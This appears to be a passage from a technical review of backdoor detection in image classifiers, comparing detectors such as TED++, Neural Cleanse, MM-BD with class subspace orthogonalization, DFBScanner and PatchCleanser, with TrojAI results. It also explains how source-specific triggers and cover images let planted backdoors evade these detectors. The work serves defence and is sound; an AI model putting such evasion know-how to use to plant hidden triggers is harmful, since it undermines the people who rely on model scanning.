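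On the traffic signs, the AUROC of TED++ for TaCT rose from 0.836 with two clean images per class to 0.964 with 20. Some defenders will have no clean images for certain classes. If the network predicts one of those classes, TED++ substitutes the most probable class for which it has images. With 40% of the classes missing, its AUROC for TaCT was 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and 0.803 on the traffic signs.

Le and colleagues also included the two published attacks that Mo and colleagues used. With five clean images per class, TED++ scored at least 0.93 on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Both attacks predate TED++, so these results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who knew about the tubes and tried to keep triggered images inside them.

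The tests also appear to be small. In the CIFAR-10 tests with clean images from all ten classes, the AUROCs for TED and TED++ are multiples of 1/2,500, as expected from 50 triggered and 50 clean images. Small samples may explain why TED's AUROC on TaCT was higher with two clean images per class (0.890) than with 20 (0.743). TED++ had a perfect AUROC, ranking every triggered image above every clean one, but its threshold was too low and its F1 was 0.952, which fits five false alarms among 50 clean images.

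Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo worked on TED, TED-LaST and TED++, so the evidence for this approach comes largely from one group of researchers. These papers do not compare TED-LaST with TED++.

### Choosing between them

The methods differ mainly in what the defender needs to have.

| Method | What it checks | Access | Clean images in the tests | What it assumes about triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
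| SCAn | Training data, or incoming images after about 50 attacks | Final representations of the images it checks | 0.3% to 18% of the dataset | Their average representation differs from that of the target class, and all classes vary in the same way |
| Beatrix | Incoming images, and classes once images have accumulated | Activations inside the network | 8 to 30 per class | Unusual combinations of features activate together |
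| TED-LaST | Incoming images | Activations from many layers | 200 per class | Their path differs from that of genuine members of the target class |
| TED++ | Incoming images | Activations from many layers | 2 to 20 per class | Their path leaves the region around the predicted class's clean images |

A defender who trains a model on untrusted data can run SCAn before deployment, remove the images it flags as suspicious, and retrain. If the defender has only the finished model, they would have to use one of the other methods, which raise an alarm only when an attacker presents the trigger. All four methods need access to the network's internal activations, so a customer who can only send images to a remote service cannot use them.

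The F1 scores understate the problem of false alarms on incoming images, because the tests behind them used equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Mo and colleagues set TED-LaST to flag 5% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger and the detector caught 96% of those, it would correctly flag 96 out of 100,000 images and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine. At the rates Tang and colleagues measured on incoming traffic signs, SCAn would raise 95 correct alarms and about 320 false ones.

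## Detecting source-specific triggers from the model alone

Someone who downloads a classifier usually has its weights and perhaps a few clean images of each class, but no training data or triggered images, so they can't use SCAn. They can still try to reconstruct the trigger, but the search has to use images on which the trigger works.

### Searching every pair of classes

Neural Cleanse misses source-specific triggers because it pools images from all classes, so its developers suggested searching each pair of classes separately. For source class s and target class t, the search minimises the same loss as before, but only over clean images of s. For the right pair, the planted trigger works on nearly all of these images, so the search has a fair chance of finding it or another trigger as small.

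PT-RED, a detector from 2022, also works on pairs. As Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe it, the program looks for the smallest pattern p that sends most images of s to t, using the loss

Σ CE(F(x + p), t)

where the sum covers the clean images x of class s. An unusually small p suggests a backdoor from s to t. PT-RED has no mask. It adds p to the pixels of the image, whereas Neural Cleanse can replace them.

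The drawback is the number of searches, because K classes have K × (K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten classes, 1,806 for 43 and 999,000 for 1,000. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed the ordinary version of Neural Cleanse at 4,383 seconds for a traffic-sign model, or about 102 seconds for each of the 43 classes. If each pair took as long, the pairwise version would need 51 hours. On a set with 200 classes, the ordinary version took more than a day, so searching all 39,800 pairs at the same rate would take over six months. A defender concerned with only one source class in the traffic-sign model, such as stop signs, would need only 42 searches.

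More searches also mean more false alarms. If the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean candidates would have masks small enough for Neural Cleanse to flag at its threshold of 2. This would produce about one false alarm when searching 43 classes, but about 41 when searching 1,806 source-target pairs. The defender would have to raise the threshold, and would then miss some real backdoors.

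Searching by pairs helps but does not solve the problem. *CASSOCK* tested a pairwise version of Neural Cleanse on its baseline source-specific attack and found detection rates of 41% and 46%. Attacks that split a class into parts have also evaded many detectors that inspect the model.

### Shortening the search

The K-Arm program saves time by abandoning unpromising candidate labels early. A team led from Purdue University developed it for TrojAI, the US government's research programme on trojans. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), K-Arm works on one label at a time and chooses the next based on how small each label's trigger is and how fast it has been shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts badly can get another turn.

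How fast a trigger shrinks matters because a planted trigger does not always look small at first. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the true target label was still larger than those for many other labels in the fifth round of optimisation, but it later stood out.

K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, and was slightly more accurate. If similar reductions carried over to pairs, the 51 hours for traffic signs would fall to between 19 hours and half an hour. With 1,000 classes, however, scanning all 999,000 pairs would still take about 12 days even at 1% of the original time per pair, and the larger images and networks would make each search slower.

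### Adding noise to the weights

Other detectors avoid reconstructing the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, disturb the network's weights and look at the mistakes that result. For each neuron, the program multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, so that the neuron's output becomes

h = σ((1 + δ)·w·h_prev + (1 + ξ)·b)

Here h_prev is the output of the previous layer, w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and σ is its activation function. The program chooses δ and ξ for all the neurons together to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible, while keeping both below a limit (0.3 on CIFAR-10).

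Any network makes mistakes under such noise. A clean network's mistakes are spread over many classes, while a large share of a backdoored network's mistakes fall in the target class because of the planted shortcut.

The noise alone gave different results from one run to the next, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. The program looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature in the representation R(x), that minimises

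CE(L(R(x)·m), y) − CE(L(R(x)·(1 − m)), y) + λ·|m|

where y is the correct label and L turns features into class scores. The first two terms move the features that produce correct labels into m. The last term keeps m small, since otherwise the program could set every value to 1 and leave nothing over. The program then classifies clean images using the noisy weights and only the leftover features, 1 − m. If the predictions pile up on one class, it flags the model.

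When Xu and colleagues added the last term to BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that uses a similar mask, the detector found 18 of 20 models with a BadNets trigger, up from 5 without the term.

BAN did well on universal triggers. It correctly classified 97.2% of the clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models, compared with 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, in tests covering five attacks and three network designs, with 20 models for each combination. It flagged none of the 60 clean models. It is also fast because it does not search class by class. A check took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on a set of 200 ImageNet classes. FeatureRE, which inverts triggers in the network's internal features, would have taken more than 400 hours on the same ImageNet classes.

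SSDT was the only source-specific attack in the study, and it also varies its trigger from image to image. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the SSDT models. Xu and colleagues report that BAN withstood the attack. They attribute this to BAN examining the weights directly, since SSDT gives triggered and genuine images similar representations.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of CIFAR-10 classes, cars as the source and aeroplanes as the target. It is also not obvious why BAN should work here. If the noise activated the shortcut only for images of cars, at most about a fifth of all images would be classified as aeroplanes, including the real aeroplanes. Perhaps the noise is strong enough to override the requirement for source-class features, so that images of other classes are also classified as the target. A test with more pairs, and with a fixed trigger instead of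 a changing one, would be more informative.

### Looking for an unusually large margin

MM-BD, from 2024, needs no clean images and makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. For each class t, it searches for the input z with the largest margin,

g_t(z) − max g_k(z)

where g_t is the raw score for class t and the maximum covers all the other classes. The input need not resemble a real image. Its developers' hypothesis is that a backdoored network overfits to its trigger, which lets the target class reach a margin that other classes cannot. The program flags a model if one class's margin is an outlier.

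MM-BD needs only one search per class, because the search can put features of any class into z. But a source-specific trigger may increase the target class's margin less than a universal one does. In the earlier toy example, a universal trigger added 15 points to the target's score and a source-specific one added 9. If the target's own features add 10 points, the largest margin would be 25 with the universal trigger and 19 with the source-specific one, compared with 10 for an ordinary class. But real classes vary, and a clean class with very distinctive features might also reach 19.

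Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 models with one source class and a small patch as the trigger. MM-BD identified the target in 66% of trials when the attacker used no cover images and 40% when the attacker did. With a faint chessboard pattern as the trigger, it identified the target in 32% of trials without cover images and in none with them.

### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

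Yang and colleagues introduced class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) in December 2025 to address the problem of the distinctive clean class. The target class can get a high score from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while any other class has only its ordinary features. If the search can't use a class's ordinary features, only the target should still get a high score.

Yang and colleagues show this first for a linear classifier, in which the score for class k is w_k·y for a feature vector y. They assume that w_k is a weighted sum of the class's training vectors, as it is in some common linear methods. For the target class, those vectors include triggered images. The highest score that any vector of length 1 can reach is the length of w_k. If y must be at right angles to every clean vector of class k, the score for a clean class is zero, because w_k is a weighted sum of those vectors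 alone. For the target class, any part of w_k that the triggered images added in a new direction can still contribute to the score.

Suppose clean features lie along the horizontal axis, an ordinary class has weights (10, 0), and the backdoored class has weights (6, 5). The weight vectors have lengths 10 and 7.8, so the backdoored class looks less suspicious. If the search is restricted to the vertical direction, the ordinary class scores 0 and the backdoored class scores 5.

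A deep network has no such neat directions, so the program has to estimate them. Using about ten clean images of class t, it fits a mask v_t that picks out the features the network needs to recognise that class. It then computes the penalty

C_t(z) = average of max(0, cos(a(z), v_t·a(x)))

over the clean images x of class t. Here a(x) is the set of activations in the last convolutional layer, and cos is the cosine similarity. The penalty is high if z activates the same features as ordinary members of the class. The CSO version of MM-BD minimises

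−[g_t(z) − max g_k(z)] + λ·C_t(z)

with λ = 400 in the experiments. Yang and colleagues added the same penalty to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

Detection of the small patch with cover images fell from 70% to 36% when the penalty used a single mask for all classes. It fell to 32% when the penalty omitted the max(0, …), which avoids rewarding a z that is the opposite of the class's usual features.

### How CSO does on source-specific triggers

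Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough published comparison of model-level detectors on triggers with cover images. Their attack uses essentially the same method as TaCT, though they call it new. They used just enough poison for a success rate of about 90%, which makes detection harder than in most earlier studies. For each attack, they trained ten models and ran each detector five times on each model. They counted a detection as successful only if the detector flagged the model and identified the right target class.

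The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with one source class and equal numbers of attack and cover images.

| Trigger | Off-source rate | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | PT-RED | PT-RED + CSO | MM-BD | MM-BD + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 24.6% | 48% | 66% | 12% | 16% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard | 24.4% | 42% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| One pixel | 4.3% | 10% | 38% | 84% | 92% | 20% | 94% |
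| Semi-transparent patch | 6.5% | 48% | 74% | 78% | 90% | 12% | 78% |
| False alarms on clean models | | 28% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 14% | 4% |

CSO improved every detector on every trigger. MM-BD gained the most and also had the fewest false alarms. PT-RED's results show that searching by pairs helps, at least when the detector models triggers the way the attacker applies them. PT-RED did very well on the chessboard and the single pixel, which the attacker adds to the image just as PT-RED adds p, but badly on the small patch, which replaces part of the image. It also had 100 clean images per class instead of ten, and it wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean models.

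The off-source rates show that two of these triggers were not very well confined. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the number of cover images for the small patch while keeping the number of attack images at 50, or 0.1% of the data.

| Cover images | Attack success rate | Off-source rate | Detected by MM-BD + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
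| 100 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 150 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

Adding 150 correctly labelled images halved the detection rate while barely affecting the attack. This is about the most direct evidence available that confining a trigger to its source class hides it from this kind of detector. But the amount of poisoned data matters too. Although the single-pixel trigger had an off-source rate of only 4.3%, the same detector found it in 94% of trials, probably because planting it took 1,500 attack images.

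Results on other data were mixed. With seven source classes and cover images, MM-BD with CSO detected 44% to 92% of the attacks on traffic signs, depending on the trigger, and 30% to 80% on a set of 40 TinyImageNet classes. The false-alarm rates were 14% and 12%, respectively. Changing the network reduced detection more. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD with CSO detected the small patch with cover images in 36% of trials on VGG-16 and 20% on a vision transformer, although plain MM-BD detected it in none. Against three published attacks designed to evade detectors, all with universal triggers, MM-BD with CSO detected 40%, 60% and 98%.

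Ten models per attack is a small sample, and running a detector five times on the same model adds little. However, Miller and Kesidis also helped develop MM-BD and PT-RED, so they had no obvious reason to make the older detectors look bad.

### What the TrojAI programme found

In all of these studies, the developers chose the attacks and ran the tests themselves. In TrojAI, which began work in 2020, research teams instead submitted their detectors as finished programs, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on hidden models, without network access. The five detection rounds on image classifiers used 6,479 models, including those released for training. Across the whole programme, about half of the models contained trojans.

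The programme included source-specific triggers from early on. Its early models classified objects, such as traffic signs, pasted onto street scenes, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon. Many triggers were source-specific, which the programme called "class-conditional", and the organisers often used cover images to plant them. Other triggers worked only in a particular place or colour, and some were filters over the whole image. A model could contain up to four triggers.

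Reese and colleagues give the results of the teams that used trigger inversion. These are the best AUROC scores.

| Round | Models | Best trigger-inversion score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,200 | 0.91 | Purdue |
| August 2020 | 1,392 | 0.91 | Purdue |
| December 2020 | 1,584 | 0.92 | Purdue |
| February 2021 | 1,583 | 0.93 | SRI |
| September 2022 | 720 | 0.86 | SRI |

In the last round, 19 submissions from another team, PL-GIFT, did better, with an average of 0.96.

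These scores are much better than Neural Cleanse's failure on TaCT would suggest, and they come from blind tests. But each score pools all the kinds of trigger in a round, so a detector could do well overall and still miss many class-conditional triggers. The teams also had hundreds of labelled example models from each round for tuning their detectors, which a defender with one downloaded model does not have.

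In an analysis of the September 2022 round, detection accuracy hardly changed with the number of triggers. It was more than 20 points lower on poisoned models that had no whole-image filter, so polygons were harder to find than filters, although filters change far more of the picture. Detectors correctly classified 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. STRIP and Activation Clustering showed the opposite pattern, doing better on ten classes than on 43, but they examine images. A model-level detector that searches for an outlier among the classes has less to compare when there are few classes.

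Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Its main weakness is the assumption that the trigger is small and consistent. It also works less well when several triggers share a target. Statistical analysis of the weights is much faster, but works best on small models and when the defender has reference models for comparison.

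Detectors easily overfitted to the models of a particular round, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training, which limits how far published detection rates can be trusted. False alarms were a problem throughout, and some came from natural features of clean models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the advantage was less reliable on models held back for a final check.

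### Reading only the last layer

The fastest recent detector relies on weight analysis. Yu and colleagues introduced DFBScanner in May 2026 for websites that have to check thousands of uploaded models. It reads only the weights of the final layer, which computes the score for class i as

z_i = w_i·R(x) + b_i

To make triggered images score highly for the target class, training has to change that class's weights w_i, its bias b_i, or both. The change takes different forms in different networks. Sometimes the average weight rises, and sometimes the bias does, or only a few of the weights change. DFBScanner therefore calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the mean, variance and length of w_i, and averages the most useful ones into a suspicion score. It flags the model if

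cos(s, s_clean) < λ

where s is the list of scores for all classes and s_clean is the average list for clean models. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoors in a set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected the same share, but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%. MM-BD detected 38.7% of the backdoors in the smaller set, falsely flagged 21.4% of the clean models, and took an average of 456 seconds. Yu and colleagues report a detection rate of 45.3% for Neural Cleanse, but their figures for the four separate datasets work out to 58.3%.

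DFBScanner needs no images, but it needs other models. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and thresholds for each kind of network and dataset. DFBScanner also worked without those models when the defender had a group of similar models, most of them clean, and looked for outliers. With three backdoored models in each group, it found 51 of the 54 backdoored models.

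None of the tests used a trigger tied to one source class. The closest was an all-to-all attack, where the wrong label depends on the true one. DFBScanner detected all 120 models attacked this way, but the attack alters the weights of every class, which should be easier to notice than a change to the weights of just one.

Another reason to doubt that the result would carry over to TaCT is that, with cover images, the earlier layers may already represent a triggered stop sign much like a speed-limit sign, so the last layer can misclassify it with little change to its weights. Yu and colleagues did detect some backdoors whose triggered images mingled with clean ones, so the last layer may still hold a trace. But an attack designed to evade DFBScanner cut its detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, which shows that a backdoor can work without leaving such a trace.

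Some models, such as CLIP, have no ordinary final layer to read. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Users often adapt it by prompt tuning, which keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a few vectors that replace words in those descriptions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors in models adapted this way.

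## Planted triggers and associations the model learned by itself

SNAFUE can make an ordinary classifier label a photo of an envelope as "carton" by pasting a cat onto it, although nobody planted that trigger. The training data contains no poisoned images to filter out, and the weights show no signs of tampering. A model scanner that flags this trigger has found a real weakness, but the detection counts as a false alarm because the scanner is meant to find planted triggers.

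Which of these matters depends on the defender. The operator of a website that checks uploaded models wants to know whether someone tampered with them, while the operator of a car's vision system wants to know whether a sticker can make the system misclassify an image, even if nobody planted the trigger.

### Why a planted trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no detector can separate planted triggers from naturally occurring features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They give two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training photos of cats without changing the labels. The trained network then became more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a photo of something else. In the other, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small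 tennis ball to a photo was enough to make the network predict "tennis ball".

Suppose an honest photographer happened to collect exactly the same pictures of cats in hats as an attacker. The two datasets would be identical, so a program that sees only the data must flag both or neither. This argument is less convincing for attacks that use wrong labels, such as BadNets and TaCT, because a person can see that a stop sign is not a speed-limit sign. But the person recognizes the error using knowledge from outside the dataset, and honest datasets contain wrong labels too.

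Existing detectors rely on assumptions, often unstated, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn from each assumption how to avoid the detector.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature can be any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square or cat ears. To define its strength, they consider networks trained on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains k images that have it. The margin is the raw score for an image's label (the attacker's label, if the image is poisoned) minus the highest score for any other class. The strength is

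s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the benefit of one more example. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images.

The reasoning is that a network does not predict the attacker's label before it has trained on any poisoned images, but does once it has trained on them all. If 500 poisoned images raise the margin from −8 to 4, the strength averages 12/500 = 0.024 per image, so it must reach at least that value at some point between 0 and 500 images. A natural feature with greater strength would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to ignore it.

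The detector is not told which feature to look for, so it searches for images that help the network learn one another's labels. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half of it, and estimated how much including each training image raises the margin on every other image. The strength of a feature is roughly the average effect that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average effect that other images have on them. They prove that if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned images are the group for which this difference is largest. An exact search for that group would take too long, so the detector starts with random groups and improves them by swapping images in and out. It then removes the 10% of images that score highest across many such searches.

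The tests covered eight attacks, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Removing the flagged images and retraining cut attack success rates from 16–99% to 0.8–3.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation Clustering had almost no effect on the four attacks with wrong labels. An earlier method, ISPL, did slightly better than the new detector on six attacks but left success rates of 10% and 26% on the other two.

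All eight datasets contained poisoned images. The program removes a fixed share of the images, so it would discard 5,000 images even from an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10.

The assumption also failed in one of the eight cases. With 5% of the data poisoned, networks trained on half the dataset had already learned the trigger thoroughly, so one more example of it made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem. However, Khaddaj and colleagues knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender might not have noticed the problem.

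### Whether the assumption holds for a source-specific trigger

None of the eight attacks tied the trigger to a source class. Under the definition, "a stop sign with a yellow square" is as much a feature as "a yellow square", but cover images make their strengths very different. Suppose a third of the images with the square are cover images. Suppose also that each attack image raises the margin on other attack images by one unit and lowers it on cover images by one unit, and that cover images do the reverse. The strength of "a yellow square" is the average over all pairs:

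(2/3)² + (1/3)² − 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 1/9

The feature "a stop sign with a yellow square" covers only the attack images and has a strength of 1. So the assumption could easily fail for the pattern alone and still hold for the pattern combined with the source class. Because the program searches for groups of images rather than patterns, it could in principle find the attack images.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, Tang and colleagues used attack images amounting to 2% of their data, which may be enough for the measured strength to level off. Second, cover images make triggered stop signs resemble genuine speed-limit signs inside the network. The genuine signs may then help the network learn the attacker's label, which would make the attack images stand out less as a group. Settling this would require an experiment with TaCT.

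### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models, including 40 image classifiers, for natural versions of published backdoor triggers. They counted a trigger only if its size, or the amount it changed the image, did not exceed that of the planted version. They found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made VGG16 assign 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos to one class.

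The table gives average success rates over 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Type of natural trigger | Images of any class | Images of one source class |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 44.5% |
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.96% |

These rates overstate how well the triggers typically work. For each model, the universal figure is the best result from five or six target classes, and the source-class figure seems to be the best from three to five pairs of classes. Tao and colleagues note that patches for one source class were generally less successful than universal ones, although the best source-class patches did better. Replacing half of a picture would also confuse most people. Tao and colleagues tested the source-class triggers only on their source class, so some of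 them may be universal.

Much of the weakness seems to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues made triggers that fooled three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others, where most worked more than 70% of the time. The only source-specific pair in this test was dogs to cats, which networks easily confuse even without a trigger.

Older detectors mostly missed these triggers. When set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP caught more than 80% of triggered images on only three of 20 ImageNet models for universal patches, and on only one for source-specific patches. Tao and colleagues suggest that natural triggers consist of features the network normally uses, so they get lost when STRIP blends in another image. Among the model scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65, while the new search found 315. The older scanners look only for patches,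 so part of the gap comes from the new search covering more kinds of trigger.

Retraining can reduce the weakness. In one ResNet18, training on freshly generated patches cut their success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but attacks that used half of another image still succeeded every time.

### Everyday objects as planted triggers

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use "natural" in a different sense in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. Their triggers are everyday objects already present in photo collections, but the attacker plants the link to the target class. They wanted to save researchers from having to photograph thousands of objects beside a trigger. Their program counts how often objects appear together in ImageNet and Open Images, and picks as the trigger an object that often appears with many others, such as jeans, which appear with guitars,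 motorcycles and umbrellas. It then chooses classes that seldom appear with one another, so that the network does not confuse their objects with the trigger. The attacker only has to relabel the photos that contain jeans.

On Open Images, networks trained on the relabelled photos assigned 68% of test images with the trigger to the target class, while networks trained without the backdoor assigned none. In this experiment, an object's frequent presence in the photos did not link it to the attacker's target until someone changed the labels. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean images from 79% to 72%.

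The poisoned images are genuine photos, which makes them hard to detect. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the models. Activation Clustering found 10% of the poisoned images and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points on average. A person checking the labels would do better, since a guitar labelled as something else is plainly wrong.

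### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

Natural triggers can cause a scanner to raise many false alarms. One clean model from the TrojAI programme had two classes of artificial road sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch that resembled one sign's symbol and made the model classify the other sign as that one, so it wrongly reported a backdoor.

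Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, try to remove such alarms by checking what a reconstructed trigger is made of. They consider a trigger natural if it relies on the same features that normally distinguish the source class from the target class. To find those features, the program looks for the smallest set of neurons in an inner layer such that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the labels. This gives a mask M1, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The program computes a second mask, M2, from source images with and without the trigger, and treats the trigger as natural if

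Σ min(M1, M2) > β × min(Σ M1, Σ M2)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If M1 = (1, 1, 0) and M2 = (1, 0.5, 0), the overlap is 1.5 and the smaller total is also 1.5, so the trigger counts as natural. If M2 = (0, 0.5, 1), the overlap is only a third of the smaller total, which suggests a planted trigger. A further check accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job.

The table shows the results for coloured-polygon triggers on TrojAI's training models.

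| TrojAI round | Planted triggers found by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Third | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Fourth | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms but also dismissed between 15% and 23% of the planted triggers that ABS had found. This tradeoff is good for a website that checks thousands of mostly clean models, but it may not be for someone about to install one model in a security system.

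Source-specific triggers could be especially easy to dismiss as natural. EX-RAY judges a trigger natural if the features it changes are the same ones that separate the two classes, and the cover images may cause an attacker's trigger to meet that test. (Class subspace orthogonalization also discounts a class's ordinary features, but during the search.) TrojAI's models included many source-specific triggers, but Liu and colleagues do not give separate results for them.

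### Masking the image instead

A defender who only wants the right label can try to cover up the trigger without finding out where it came from. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by classifying each image many times with a blank square in different places. The square normally has 36 possible positions and is large enough that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

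For the envelope with a cat pasted on it, most squares leave the cat visible and the network outputs "carton", but a few hide the cat and it outputs "envelope". If all 36 labels had agreed, the program would have accepted that label. Because they differ, it takes each square that produced a minority label and adds a second square in every position. When the first square already hides the cat, the label stays "envelope" wherever the second square goes, so the program returns "envelope". If a first square hid only half the cat and produced a third label, such as "packet", one of the second squares would hide the whole cat and change the label to "envelope". The program would then discard "packet" because the labels disagreed. If it discards every minority label, it returns the majority label.

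This procedure comes with a guarantee, called a certificate. If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of squares, no patch of the assumed size can make the program return a wrong label. The proof rules out the three ways this could happen:

- The first answers cannot all be wrong, because at least one square hides the patch.
- A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because one of the second squares hides the patch and gives the correct label.
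- The program cannot fall back on a wrong majority, because the correct label would then be a minority answer, and the square that hides the patch would make it survive.

The proof does not depend on what the patch contains or on which other images it would fool. It applies equally to an optimised pattern, a planted sticker and a photo of a cat, so tying a trigger to one source class does not help the attacker.

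The method can also misclassify clean images. If a small tennis ball lies beside a dog and the correct label is "tennis ball", hiding the ball may lead to a unanimous prediction of "dog". This seems to be rare on ImageNet, where a vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.9% when the masking squares were sized for a patch covering 2% of the image.

### How large a patch the certificate covers

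SNAFUE pastes a patch of 100 by 100 pixels into an image of 256 by 256, which is about 15% of the area. Xiang and colleagues used images of 224 by 224, where the same patch would be about 88 pixels wide. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k square positions in each direction, the distance between positions is s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and the width of the blank square is

m = p + s − 1

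With six positions in each direction, an 88-pixel patch gives s = 23 and m = 110. Two squares of width m can hide almost half of the picture, and the network has to recognise it from what remains.

| Patch width | Share of the image | Width of the blank square | Certified ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 46.1% |
| 88 pixels (SNAFUE's patch) | 15% | 110 pixels | Not reported |
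| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 20.5% |

Linear interpolation between the neighbouring results suggests that about a third of images would have a certificate against a patch of SNAFUE's size. The share is probably lower for the pairs of classes that SNAFUE mostly studied, because the network already confuses them and hiding part of the object is more likely to change its answer. The certificate covers the worst possible patch, but most of SNAFUE's photos are much weaker, so PatchCleanser might recover the right label for many images that have no certificate. Xiang and colleagues did not test particular attacks, since certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack the certificate covers.

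The defender also has to guess the patch's size and shape, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is larger than expected. On 500 images, the certified share fell from 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture to 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. The certificate doesn't protect against colour filters or faint noise over the whole image. Checking an image took about two-thirds of a second. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) keeps the double masking and tries to improve the classifier's training, on which the certificate depends.

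Tao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on natural triggers and certified close to 0% of the images. They attribute this to triggers that spread over a large area, which is a good explanation for filters and noise but not for small patches. They appear to have run the certificate on images that already carried the trigger, although it is designed for clean ones. Most pairs of masking squares would leave the trigger visible and the label wrong, so the certificate would fail even if PatchCleanser returned the correct label. The share of triggered images that it labels correctly would be a fairer measure, but they do not report it.

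## Helping people identify a hidden trigger

A detector may report that a model has a backdoor, and perhaps the attacker's target class, without revealing what the trigger looks like. An operator who learns that the trigger is a fork can search the training photos for mislabelled pictures of forks and retrain the model without them. Trigger inversion produces a pattern, but the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that such patterns often contain nothing a person can identify.

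*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* measures how well different tools help people identify a trigger. The researchers planted recognisable triggers in a network, ran each tool on it, and asked people to name the triggers from the tool's output. They knew the right answers because they had planted the triggers. When a network has formed an association by itself, as with bees, traffic lights and flies, nobody knows the right answer for sure.

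### Twelve planted triggers

The researchers took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and retrained it for two epochs on partly poisoned data. This planted all the triggers in the same network and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
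| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
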